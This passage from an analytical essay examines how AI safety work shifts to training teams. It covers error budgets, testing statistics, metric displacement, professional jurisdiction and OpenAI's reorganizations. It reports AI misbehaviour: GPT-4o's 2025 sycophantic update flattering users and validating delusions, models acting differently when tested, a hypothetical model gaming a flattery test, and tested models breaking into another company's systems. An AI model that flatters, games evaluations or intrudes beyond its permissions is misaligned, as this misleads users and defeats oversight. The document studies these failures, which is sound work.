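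Adding severe failures to the same budget can also permit many of them. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a weighted budget in which a critical failure counts as 3 points and a medium one as 1. A customer service chatbot is allowed 5 points per 1,000 requests. At a million requests a day, it could have more than 1,600 critical failures and stay within budget. Larger weights would lower that number, but no weight makes sense for a failure that the company must not allow even once.

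The threat to hand a service back is also much weaker in AI safety. Developers who get an unreliable service back have to answer its alarms at night, but if a safety team stops working on a dangerous model, most of the harm may fall on people outside the company.

### Why rare, severe failures do not fit

Google found that error budgets did not suit every kind of failure in its own services. Tim Falzone and Treynor Sloss wrote for the computing association USENIX in 2024 that error budgets had worked well for simple web services, but that losses such as privacy breaches called for "error budgets of zero". A budget of zero gives no warning, because the first failure to count against it is one the company had to prevent.

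In 2021 a Google program that trims unused computing capacity received wrong figures and scheduled a large cut for a critical service. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but the system sent no alert about the pending cut. During those weeks the mistake used up none of the error budget, because no user had yet noticed anything wrong. A major outage followed. Google now also uses hazard analysis, in which engineers work out how a system could get into a dangerous state before it does. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that these studies take weeks of an engineer's time and have revealed hundreds of ways for things to go wrong.

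An AI company could instead test a model many times before release and show that severe failures are rare enough. The number of tests it needs follows from a short calculation. Let p be the chance of a failure in one trial:

- The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ.
- The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean record 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
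- For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule, which statisticians published in 1983, to tests of AI models.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

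If one failure occurs, the last figure rises to about 4.7 million. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, since a model that answers 100 million requests a day would fail on 100 of them.

Small tests can therefore look reassuring whatever the true failure rate. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which a tool failed at random at chosen rates. At rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, none of the 90 runs, each of 50 trials, had a failure. A run of 50 trials without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 6%.

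The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three million rewordings of one question are not independent, and attackers will ask things the testers did not think of. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test.

Better tests can reduce the number of trials needed. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failure of this attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers on an ordinary test for a harm with a rate of one in 1,000. But to know that an attack is this good, testers need models they already know are unsafe.

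Specialists could still borrow the idea of agreeing on a limit beforehand. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a statistical rule for stopping tests once the chance of a previously unseen failure is below a chosen threshold. If a company set the threshold early, the release date would have less influence on when testing stopped. But whatever statistical rule is used, a test record with no failures cannot establish a failure rate below the 3/n limit.

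### Budgets and capability thresholds

For severe harms, AI companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds rather than error budgets. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon, at which the company promises to add safeguards or hold the model back. Like an error budget, a threshold commits the company before a particular release is at stake, but it responds to what a model can do rather than to failures that have already happened.

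| | Error budget | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Failures that users have already suffered | What a model can do in tests |
| Who or what measures it | Mostly monitoring software | People who design and interpret the tests |
| How the restriction ends | Old failures drop out of the period | The company shows that its safeguards are adequate |
| What the production team wants | Fewer failures, so that it can launch more | A capable model that stays below the threshold |

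A threshold is the better tool for preventing a catastrophe, because the company can act before anyone is hurt. It also avoids part of the counting problem, because one reproducible success shows that a model has an ability, however rarely the model would use it in practice. Failing to find the ability is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

Thresholds give specialists less leverage than error budgets in other respects. People have to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, which brings back the arguments that automatic measurement avoids. Developers under an error budget benefit from finding faults early, but a training team benefits from weak tests, because it avoids extra work and delay if its model stays below the threshold. A team that has used up its error budget can wait for old failures to drop out of the 30-day window, whereas a model's dangerous ability remains.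 A company under competitive pressure may therefore find it easier to raise the threshold than to meet its requirements.

A company could use an error budget alongside its thresholds if it counted dangerous conditions instead of disasters. Google's pending capacity cut was one such condition, and it lasted for weeks. An AI company could count the hours in which a monitor for dangerous behavior was not running, or the days by which a required test was overdue, and stop new training runs when the total passed an agreed limit. Software can measure both directly, and these lapses happen often enough to count. A low total would show that the safeguards were running, but the company would still need other evidence that they worked.

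## How measures replace aims when duties change hands

An AI company that counts the hours its monitors are off gives its engineers a good reason to keep the monitors running. But an old monitor that never crashes would score very well on this measure even if it never raised an alarm.

Metric displacement occurs when a measure replaces the aim it was meant to track. A popular version of the idea, called Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

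Suppose the hypothetical payment company gives its developers 30 days to fix each security flaw and reports the share they fix on time. In one month, the developers have 100 flaws to fix and 100 hours to fix them. Ninety are minor and take an hour each, and ten are serious and take 20 hours each. If the developers start with the minor flaws, they fix all 90 on time and the company reports 90%. If they start with the serious flaws, they fix five and the company reports 5%. A manager who looks only at the percentage will prefer the first plan, even though it leaves all ten serious flaws open to attackers.

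Metric displacement differs from both honest measurement error and ceremonial adoption. If the company's software started the clock a week late, that would be measurement error, and correcting the clock would correct the percentage. Under metric displacement, every figure may be accurate, since the developers did fix 90 flaws on time. In ceremonial adoption, the company publishes the deadline and developers carry on as before, whereas metric displacement changes their work for the worse. Asking whether a practice has ever changed a decision will therefore identify ceremonial adoption but not metric displacement.

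### Why a transfer invites it

A security specialist with ten years' experience can say which of two flaws worries her more. Her manager, who probably did the same job, can question her about it, so neither of them needs a score. When developers take over security work, their manager has to weigh it against features, delivery dates and costs, which all come with numbers, so security work without a number is easy to put off.

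The central group also wants a numerical target, because it no longer reads most of the code and has too few specialists to judge each team's work by talking to people. A target is a reasonable answer to both problems, but whoever writes it will tend to choose the part of the work that is easiest to count, and the target will leave out much of the specialist's judgment.

### The multitask argument

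Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an employer can measure only some of what it wants. They began with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests did not cover. Rewarding one task encourages effort on it but draws effort away from others.

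In their model, people do a certain amount of work without any bonus, and they don't mind which task they do because an hour on any task is equally tiring. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, an hour on it always pays better, so people spend no time on the unmeasured task. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

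A small example shows how large the loss can be. A team has 10 units of effort to divide between measured work, *m*, and unmeasured work, *u*. The total value is 4√m + 6√u. The square roots mean that the first units of effort on each kind of work achieve more than later ones, and the larger coefficient on √u means that unmeasured work is more valuable for the same effort.

| Measured work (m) | Unmeasured work (u) | Value the company can see (4√m) | Total value |
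|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 19.0 |
| 3.1 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.9 | 22.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 12.6 | 12.6 |

Effort is best split so that a little more would add the same value to either task, which happens when 2/√m = 3/√u, so *u* is 9/4 of *m*. An even split is almost as good. If the company rewards only *m* and the team puts all its effort there, the visible value rises by 41% from the even split while the total falls by 43%. The reward might also make people work harder, but they would need more than 31 units of effort, over three times as much, to get back to the value of the even split.

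A strong reward on a partial measure can therefore be worse than no reward, but only if measured and unmeasured work compete for time. If fixing the flaws on a list teaches developers the code and helps them notice other flaws, rewarding those fixes encourages both, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show that stronger incentives then make sense. Professional pride also keeps many people doing work that nobody counts. The model fits some real contracts. Factories that pay by the piece often check quality carefully, and electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure.

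### Numbers that moved without the aim

Changing a severity rating can lower a count without changing the software. An outside analyst attributed part of the fall in the number of Microsoft's security bulletins to a new rating scale, but Microsoft disputed that explanation. A team whose deadline depends on a flaw's rating can also gain time by lowering the rating.

Boeing's falling defect count is doubtful for a similar reason, because inspectors reported pressure to have defects fixed without recording them. In a cruder case in 1989, a South Carolina teacher gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

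The best evidence concerns training against phishing, emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Companies commonly report how many employees have completed a security course. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) describes a study that sent ten simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organization over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the mandatory annual course were about as likely to click as those who had completed it long ago or were overdue. Even a 100% completion rate would therefore be a poor guide to how many people an attacker could fool. The study compared recent with older training, so it can't rule out a lasting benefit from a person's first course.

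The organization also randomly assigned employees to receive one of four kinds of short lesson whenever they clicked, or to a control group that saw only an error page. Across the ten emails, the trained groups' failure rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. People spent 10 seconds or less on more than half of the lessons and completed only 24% of all lessons. Counting completed lessons could also mislead, because among employees who received static-page lessons, those who had completed more were more likely to click later, after the researchers had allowed for earlier failures. Employees who had completed more interactive lessons were less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

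Some companies track the click rate itself, which is closer to the aim but depends heavily on the email. In the control group, 1.6% clicked on a message about an Outlook password and 31% on one about vacation policy. Switching from the vacation email to the password email would lower the click rate by about 29 points, some 17 times the effect of the training, without teaching anyone anything. Ho and colleagues point out that earlier studies reporting a decline in clicks had no control group, so less convincing emails could have caused it. A security team that has to show progress every quarter has a reason to choose easy-to-spot emails, though Ho and colleagues did not find that any team had done so on purpose.

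### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and then published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

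The trouble began in reinforcement learning, where a mix of signals scores each answer. These signals cover things like whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can also favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

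Changes that look harmless alone can do this in combination. Suppose, using invented figures, that a flattering answer loses 2 points on the main signal and gains 3 from user ratings. If user ratings have a weight of *w* and the main signal has a weight of 1 − *w*, the net score for flattery is 3*w* − 2(1 − *w*), which is positive only when *w* is above 40%. Two changes that each raise *w* from 25% to 35% would both pass when tested separately. Together they raise it to 45%, and training starts to reward flattery.

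*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and put the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety into A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Users preferred the answers from one version, called HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. Choosing the winner this way could favor flattery even without the new training signal, because among equally useful versions the most flattering one may well be the most popular.

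Averages from such trials can also hide severe harm to a few people, as Windows quality measures did in 2018. OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of a sample of users. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and all seven might give a thumbs-up to a version that agreed with their delusions.

People inside OpenAI also tried the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some of these expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that members of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy.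 The two accounts could both be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. Which one is closer to the truth matters because overruling a specific warning is harder to excuse than overruling vague unease.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its pre-release checks, although its Model Spec discouraged the behavior and a competitor, Anthropic, had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The existing tests gave good results, so the company had to decide whether to hold back a popular update based only on testers' impressions. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

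The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained that the chatbot's praise was absurd. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That previous version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to lose the March update's gains in math, science and coding. The April version drew attention because the change was so large. A company that raises a measure in smaller steps may never get such a clear complaint.

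OpenAI promised to treat behavioral problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news item, reports that by OpenAI's own measurements, sycophantic replies in targeted tests then fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5, released that August.

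The episode is strong evidence that a measure can replace an aim in both training and release decisions. It is weaker evidence about what happens when duties change hands, because OpenAI had not given the testers' job to anyone else. The testers had no authority over the release.

### Why expert judgment is not enough

Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B tests over its testers. That judgment is easier to make in hindsight, and it should also take account of the testers' record beyond this one success. If the March update went through the same review, they either missed its sycophancy or failed to stop it.

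False alarms are another drawback. If serious behavior problems are rare, most of the testers' objections may be wrong, as most of the payment company's scanner alarms were. A company that blocked every update the testers objected to would then delay many good ones, including some that might fix other problems.

Experts also cannot read enough conversations to reliably catch rare failures. Fourteen people who each read 100 conversations a day for a five-day week would get through 7,000. If a dangerous reply occurs in one conversation in 10,000, they have about an even chance of never seeing it. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so a failure that rare could still affect many people.

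An automatic measure can cover far more than a small group of readers can, and it can find patterns they would miss. Willison quotes a 2026 study in which Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall. Dividing them by subject showed that this average was misleading, since the rate was 38% in conversations about spirituality and 25% in those about relationships.

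Testers' taste is a problem too, because a tester who prefers a reserved manner could mistake ordinary warmth for sycophancy. Popularity with users is a useful check on that. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend.

### Keeping the measure tied to the aim

One remedy is to replace measures before people have learned to satisfy them. In October 2025 OpenAI published results from new tests on emotional reliance and mental health. It had built the tests around cases that its existing models still handled badly, and it said the tests might change. Changing the tests keeps them from becoming too easy but makes scores hard to compare over time, and the phishing emails show how badly this can distort a trend. A company can avoid the distortion by running the old model on the new test, which serves the same purpose as the control group in the phishing study.

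A company can also keep some measures out of training and performance reviews. If scores on a private set of questions stay flat while the official scores rise, the official scores probably no longer measure progress toward the aim. This check works only as long as nobody rewards the private scores.

Outside auditors have less reason than the company to want a good result, and they may measure something different. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found the new model better at detecting mental health problems but unable to notice harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The same month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. Both findings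 can be true, because a model can improve greatly on the replies a company tests and still fail in conversations that run for hours.

Regulators can demand internal records as well as test the product. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Investigators could learn from such records what the testers wrote before the launch, but the subpoena came more than a year too late to affect the decision to launch.

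The remedy Holmstrom and Milgrom derive from their model is to give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest, with weak ones. This favors a separate safety team whose pay does not depend on usage figures. However, it requires tasks that people can do separately, as two teachers can take different lessons. The same training signals shape an AI model's usefulness and its honesty, so a company can more easily have a separate team judge the model than divide the work of training it.

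Qualitative grounds for blocking a release need their own rules, or people will again overrule them when the numbers look good. Testers could name the behavior that worries them and attach examples, and the person who wants to launch could be required to answer in writing. An objection would then lead first to a few days of investigation, and perhaps to a new test, so a false alarm would be much less disruptive than under an automatic veto.

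Somebody also needs the power to block, and OpenAI did not say in its post-mortem who would have it. In August 2025 the company moved the Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers, into the larger post-training group, according to *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*, a TechCrunch report reprinted by Ammon News. The move put the team closer to the training signals that had caused the trouble. It also had the team report to the head of the group whose models it judged.

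Two months later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Anyone who wanted to block a popular update that autumn would have been asking colleagues to risk missing the goal.

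## Professional jurisdiction: who owns a technique

The OpenAI testers who disliked the April 2025 update could give their opinion, but nobody had to treat it as decisive. A doctor's opinion about an illness carries more weight because patients, employers and courts accept that doctors have authority over illness. Sociologists call an occupation's recognized claim to define and handle a kind of problem its jurisdiction. Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) sets out an influential theory of how occupations gain and lose jurisdictions.

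### How occupations compete for problems

Abbott saw occupations as rivals for a limited supply of problems, pressing their claims in the law, in public opinion and in the workplace. To hold a jurisdiction, an occupation's members need knowledge that lets them "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it" (Abbott, quoted in *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people). He called these steps diagnosis, inference and treatment. For example, a security engineer reading a crash report may recognize that the program wrote past the end of its memory (diagnosis), work out whether an attacker could exploit the error (inference), and decide how to repair it (treatment).

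Work that requires inference is hard for others to take over. If every crash of one kind needed the same repair, an engineer could write down the steps and any developer could follow them. Abbott's history of librarians includes a similar case. *The system of professions*, a 2019 review of his book of the same name, reports that cataloguing was once an esoteric skill but became clerical work within the profession after librarians turned it into written rules. Librarians meanwhile gained new work in schools.

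An occupation protects itself with abstract knowledge, meaning general principles that its members can apply to new problems or use to redefine another occupation's problem as their own. Jappe, Pithan and Heinze (2018), in *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?*, repeat Abbott's example of psychiatrists, who claimed to know more than lawyers about personal responsibility for crime. AI researchers do something similar when they describe a chatbot's flattery as a fault in what training rewards, which makes it an alignment problem instead of a matter of tone.

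Few of these contests leave one occupation in full control. Abbott distinguished five lesser outcomes, which he called limited settlements.

| Settlement | How the occupations share the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subordination | One directs the other | Doctors and nurses |
| Intellectual jurisdiction | One controls the knowledge and lets others practice | Specialists write a treatment protocol that nurses carry out |
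| Division of labor | Each does an equal part, and the parts depend on each other | Architects and engineers |
| Advisory jurisdiction | One may interpret or partly modify what the other does | Clergy who explain the meaning of an illness that doctors treat |
| Client differentiation | Each serves different clients | Some lawyers serve companies and others serve individuals |

Abbott considered advisory jurisdiction the weakest kind. The difference between advisory and intellectual jurisdiction matters for absorption, and a good way to tell them apart is to look at who maintains the technique. A security team that writes the rules for a scanner run by developers has intellectual jurisdiction over scanning. If the developers also write the rules and only ask the security team for comments, the team's jurisdiction is advisory.

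Professions can divide authority over the same task in different ways. Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, found seven countries that let nurses prescribe. Some nurses prescribed independently, others only under strict conditions and a doctor's supervision. Nurses seemed to get wider prescribing rights where the aim was efficiency. If this pattern holds in software, developers who take over security work because specialists are scarce will tend to get authority over that work too.

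Abbott's theory explains such outcomes better than it predicts them. The 2019 review points out that the theory has no way to weigh its many factors against one another, so it can suggest where occupations will clash but not which will win. Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016), in *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, add that Abbott's concept lacks testable parameters.

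### Two groups of safety specialists in the same laboratories

Ruthanne Huising, who studies organizations, observed a contest of this kind at an American research university she calls Eastern. In 1999 government inspectors found no major violations in its laboratories, but they were alarmed that staff could not explain how the university managed safety rules. Eastern agreed to set up a management system that would, in effect, absorb much of the central specialists' daily safety work into academic departments. The specialists would continue to train researchers, handle licenses and advise on new risks.

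*To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) compares two of the specialist groups. Health physicists dealt with radioactive materials, and biosafety officers with viruses, toxins and other biological materials. They had similar qualifications and legal powers, and nothing in the previous 50 years of records had upset the arrangement. Huising spent four months working alongside both groups, then returned several days a month for 22 months. She carried out 61 interviews and compared the groups in the 71 laboratories that both oversaw, so both were dealing with the same researchers.

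The biosafety officers concentrated on expert work. They reviewed research plans, read the scientific journals and inspected each laboratory once a year, while contractors and laboratory staff handled the waste. The health physicists did everything themselves, including hauling the waste, and visited each laboratory two or three times a month. Huising calls menial tasks such as hauling waste "scut work", a term from hospitals.

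Health physicists and biosafety officers both required laboratories to keep their doors closed, and researchers carrying chemicals from room to room hated the rule. When they complained to a health physicist, he sympathized, repeated the rule with a grin, and looked in over the next two days to check the door. The biosafety officers were seldom there, so complaints went to the managers instead. The managers' staff asked which regulation required closed doors. The officers had based the rule on their own judgment, not on a regulation, and the university dropped it.

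Other disputes went the same way. Researchers raised 13 complaints about the biosafety officers' advice and practices, and 11 reached managers. None of their seven complaints about the health physicists did. If complaints about either group had been equally likely to reach managers, the chance that none of those seven would do so would be about 1 in 2,000. This calculation treats the complaints as independent, which they probably were not, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

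An earlier paper, *The Erosion of Expert Control Through Censure Episodes* (Huising, 2014), explains how complaints reduced specialists' control. Managers who want to depend less on experts need the experts to write down what they know, and experts rarely agree to that. At Eastern, both groups made a show of cooperating but wrote nothing. But each complaint gave managers a reason to examine one long-standing practice and label it a problem, even if it had largely worked. The biosafety officers then had to write procedures that department managers could use to oversee the work without the officers. Managers also transferred the disposal of needles and broken glass from the officers to the health physicists.

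Huising's studies measure authority rather than safety, and she doesn't report whether laboratories became more dangerous when the biosafety officers lost work. Before the reorganization, the two groups had shown no difference in recorded accidents. With only two groups at one university, the effect of scut work is also hard to separate from that of the specialists' personalities. She notes that the researchers had higher status than the specialists, and that complaints mattered only once there was a system to collect them.

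The health physicists' method also makes outside auditing harder. One of them liked fixing problems on the spot because it left no record and nobody outside the laboratory found out. This encouraged researchers to cooperate, but Boeing's inspectors described managers who also wanted defects fixed without a record. An outside auditor who finds an empty file can't tell whether researchers are cooperating with safety staff or managers are keeping defects off the record.

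### What specialists lose by withdrawing to policy work

The biosafety officers had chosen the part of the job that many experts would prefer, and the choice did them little harm until the university reorganized. Central security groups make a similar choice when they move from reviewing code to writing standards. They lose touch with the code, and developers come to know them mainly as rule-makers. A written standard also makes it easier for others to do the work without them.

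Written instructions may not contain everything the specialists know. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* describes a view that Huising developed with a colleague, Pakarinen, that expertise depends on relationships and circumstances and cannot be separated from them and written down. On this view, a company that hands over only documents overestimates how much expertise it has passed on. For example, a health physicist who sensed from the tension in a laboratory that its staff were about to make mistakes could hardly have put that ability in a manual.

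Specialists could deliberately keep some menial work, such as sorting a scanner's alarms or repairing a broken test. A company with six security specialists and 800 developers, the medians in the largest survey of security programs, would have 100 teams if its developers worked in groups of eight. If a specialist spent two hours with each team every two weeks, the visits would take 200 of the specialists' 480 working hours in that period. That is a lot, but the company could limit the visits to teams whose mistakes would do the most harm.

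### Testers, security engineers and reliability engineers

**Testers** were subordinate to developers, and at Microsoft they then lost most of their separate jurisdiction. *Practitioners Testimonials about Software Testing* (2021) records complaints that companies leave testers out of decisions and blame them for poor quality, but reward developers for good quality. Juran's chief inspectors had the same grievance. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026) describes an informal hierarchy between developers and testers, who should in principle be equal, and cites a survey in which developers saw testing as mundane. This may be partly because testers have to criticize their colleagues' work. *Exploring Emotional Intelligence in Software Testing* (2026) observes that nobody notices when testers succeed, but people hold them responsible for failures.

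This evidence supports the view that testers were subordinate to developers, but it does not show that their low status caused the merger. Microsoft also wanted faster feedback. Under Abbott's theory, the testers' main technique was also easy for developers to take over, because both groups wrote code. The testers' skill at imagining unusual cases was less routine, and former testers kept using that skill in the Skype team that dropped the distinction between testers and developers early.

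For routine checks, security engineers reached a settlement closest to intellectual jurisdiction. At Microsoft, for example, developers ran the scanners and specialists updated them. Specialists kept firmer control of work that requires fresh reasoning, such as investigating incidents. Attackers help preserve that control, since each new kind of attack presents a problem that nobody has yet reduced to rules. Many security groups have less influence over decisions about which bugs matter most, and their role there looks advisory.

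Google divides labor between developers, who build a service, and reliability engineers, who run it. Each group can impose burdens on the other through the error budget and the threat to hand the service back. There is also some client differentiation, because the reliability engineers run only some services and developers run the rest. This reading depends on Google's description of its own practice. At GitLab, senior managers can relax a team's reliability target for a business goal, so the people who measure reliability are closer to advisers.

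### What the theory predicts for AI safety researchers

Suppose safety researchers invent a test for flattery. At first only they can run it, because somebody has to decide which conversations to include and whether an odd answer counts. After a year they have written these decisions into a grading program, and the training team runs it on every new version of the model. The researchers hear about the test only when a score looks strange. They can explain the score, but the training team decides what to do, so the researchers' jurisdiction is advisory. To keep a field of their own, they move on to something nobody knows how to test yet, such as whether a model is hiding its abilities.

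Learning from human feedback, now an ordinary step in training, has already gone through the first part of this sequence.

The case of security suggests that specialists can keep more than an advisory role after their technique becomes routine. Security specialists continued to maintain scanning because new attacks kept appearing. Safety researchers could likewise keep maintaining their tests if each new model made the old ones unreliable. But a training team often knows more about its own models than a separate safety team does, so it could take over that maintenance too. Safety researchers are therefore more likely than security engineers to end up as advisers, unless they know something about how models fail that the training team does not.

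Evidence on specialists inside AI companies is thin. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) studied AI ethics staff, a neighboring occupation, and found that many of their strategies relied heavily on personal initiative and emotional labor. People with a secure jurisdiction would need to rely less on either. Safety researchers may be better placed than ethics staff, since some of their techniques also make models more useful to customers.

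### Does the theory fit AI safety?

AI safety researchers have no license and no legal monopoly, unlike the doctors and lawyers in Abbott's book. Other AI developers don't need a license either, which *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) calls an oddity, since their systems can replace the decisions of people who do need one. But the workplace is also one of the three arenas in Abbott's theory, and software testers lost their jurisdiction there without any change in the law. Legal backing doesn't guarantee that a profession keeps its jurisdiction either, as the biosafety officers found.

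The lack of closed membership may have more effect on whose tests people use. Jappe and colleagues studied research on citation measures, which rate scientists' work by how often others cite it, and found 169 new measures since 1972. People on the fringes of the field had introduced as many of them as people at its center. No group of specialists had the authority to settle which measures were sound, so the companies that sell citation databases set the standards in practice. If AI safety researchers cannot agree on which tests are adequate, the companies that sell the models could likewise end up choosing.

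*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) proposes licensing AI developers as one profession, like doctors, so that they could refuse unethical work without suffering for it. Such a license might protect an engineer who objects to a release, but it would not give safety researchers their own jurisdiction, since the training team would hold the same license.

A more serious objection is that safety and capability researchers may not be two separate occupations. They share much of their training and can change jobs easily, so a researcher who loses a technique to the training team can follow it there. Microsoft's testers had a similar choice, and many became developers. Where people can move like this, Abbott's picture of rival groups defending their territory explains their motives less convincingly. His point about routine technique still applies, and techniques should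 transfer faster because the receiving team has less to learn.

Shared training also helps with problems that fall between two jurisdictions. At Eastern, a graduate student asked a biosafety officer where to throw away a needle with both blood and radioactive material on it, and got the wrong answer. ChatGPT's flattery also fell between two jurisdictions, because it pleased users while misleading them. Someone who has worked on both products and safety is more likely to recognize such a problem. But a safety researcher who hopes to join the training team next year may be slower to criticize its work.

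When a profession loses control of a technique, the technique may have succeeded. Abbott's theory is about how occupations fare, but the public has different interests. Readers can find books in a well-catalogued library whether a librarian or a clerk wrote the entries. Similarly, a researcher who invents a test for flattery should be pleased if every training team runs it, even if nobody remembers who invented it.

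A company can tell a successful handover from neglect by checking what happens when the technique stops working. Suppose a new model learns to pass the flattery test while flattering users in ways the test does not cover. If the training team notices and rewrites the test, it has fully taken over the technique, and the researchers were right to move on. If the team keeps reporting good scores, nobody owns the technique, and the test has become outdated like the payment company's scanner.

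## What the precedents predict for AI training teams, and what has happened so far

Since 2024 OpenAI has dissolved or moved several of its safety teams, and in July 2026 it disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. These events are a first chance to check what the quality and security cases predict for AI training teams.

### Six predictions

1. **Training teams will fully take over tasks whose results are quick to check.** Brian Harry's developers at Microsoft took over testing once they had tests that ran with every change.
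2. **Specialists will keep standards, adversarial testing and investigations.** Central security groups kept all three after developers began running the scanners.
3. **Specialists' power to stop a release will lapse unless the company agrees in advance when they can use it.** Google's error budgets set such terms. Most companies in the largest survey of security programs had defined checkpoints, but fewer than half got credit for enforcing them.
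4. **Measured work will crowd out unmeasured work.** Production departments at the Hawthorne Works, with schedules to meet, left quality to the inspectors.
5. **Documents will outlast the practice they describe.** Under ISO 9000, some companies kept perfect records of procedures that their staff supported only superficially.
6. **A public failure will bring recentralization.** Boeing restored many inspections after its regulator's rulings, and Microsoft put deputy security chiefs under a central chief after the 2023 email theft.

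Anyone who already knows what happened can choose predictions that fit, so a match here is weaker evidence than a correct forecast made in 2023 would have been.

### How OpenAI reorganized its safety work

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. According to TNW, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The Information reported that OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its wider research division. That October, OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team and moved its members to other teams after the leader resigned. The team had advised on preparing for much more capable AI.

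Dissolving a team does not necessarily end its work. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI director Zico Kolter said during a court case that about 200 people at the company worked on safety. He also said that other teams were doing some of the dissolved teams' research, though "some" could mean most of it or very little.

The Mission Alignment team is a poor test of absorption. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created it in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making sure that highly capable AI benefits everyone, although TNW calls it Superalignment's successor. When OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026, its seven employees joined other teams and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", but no known technique passed to the people who train models.

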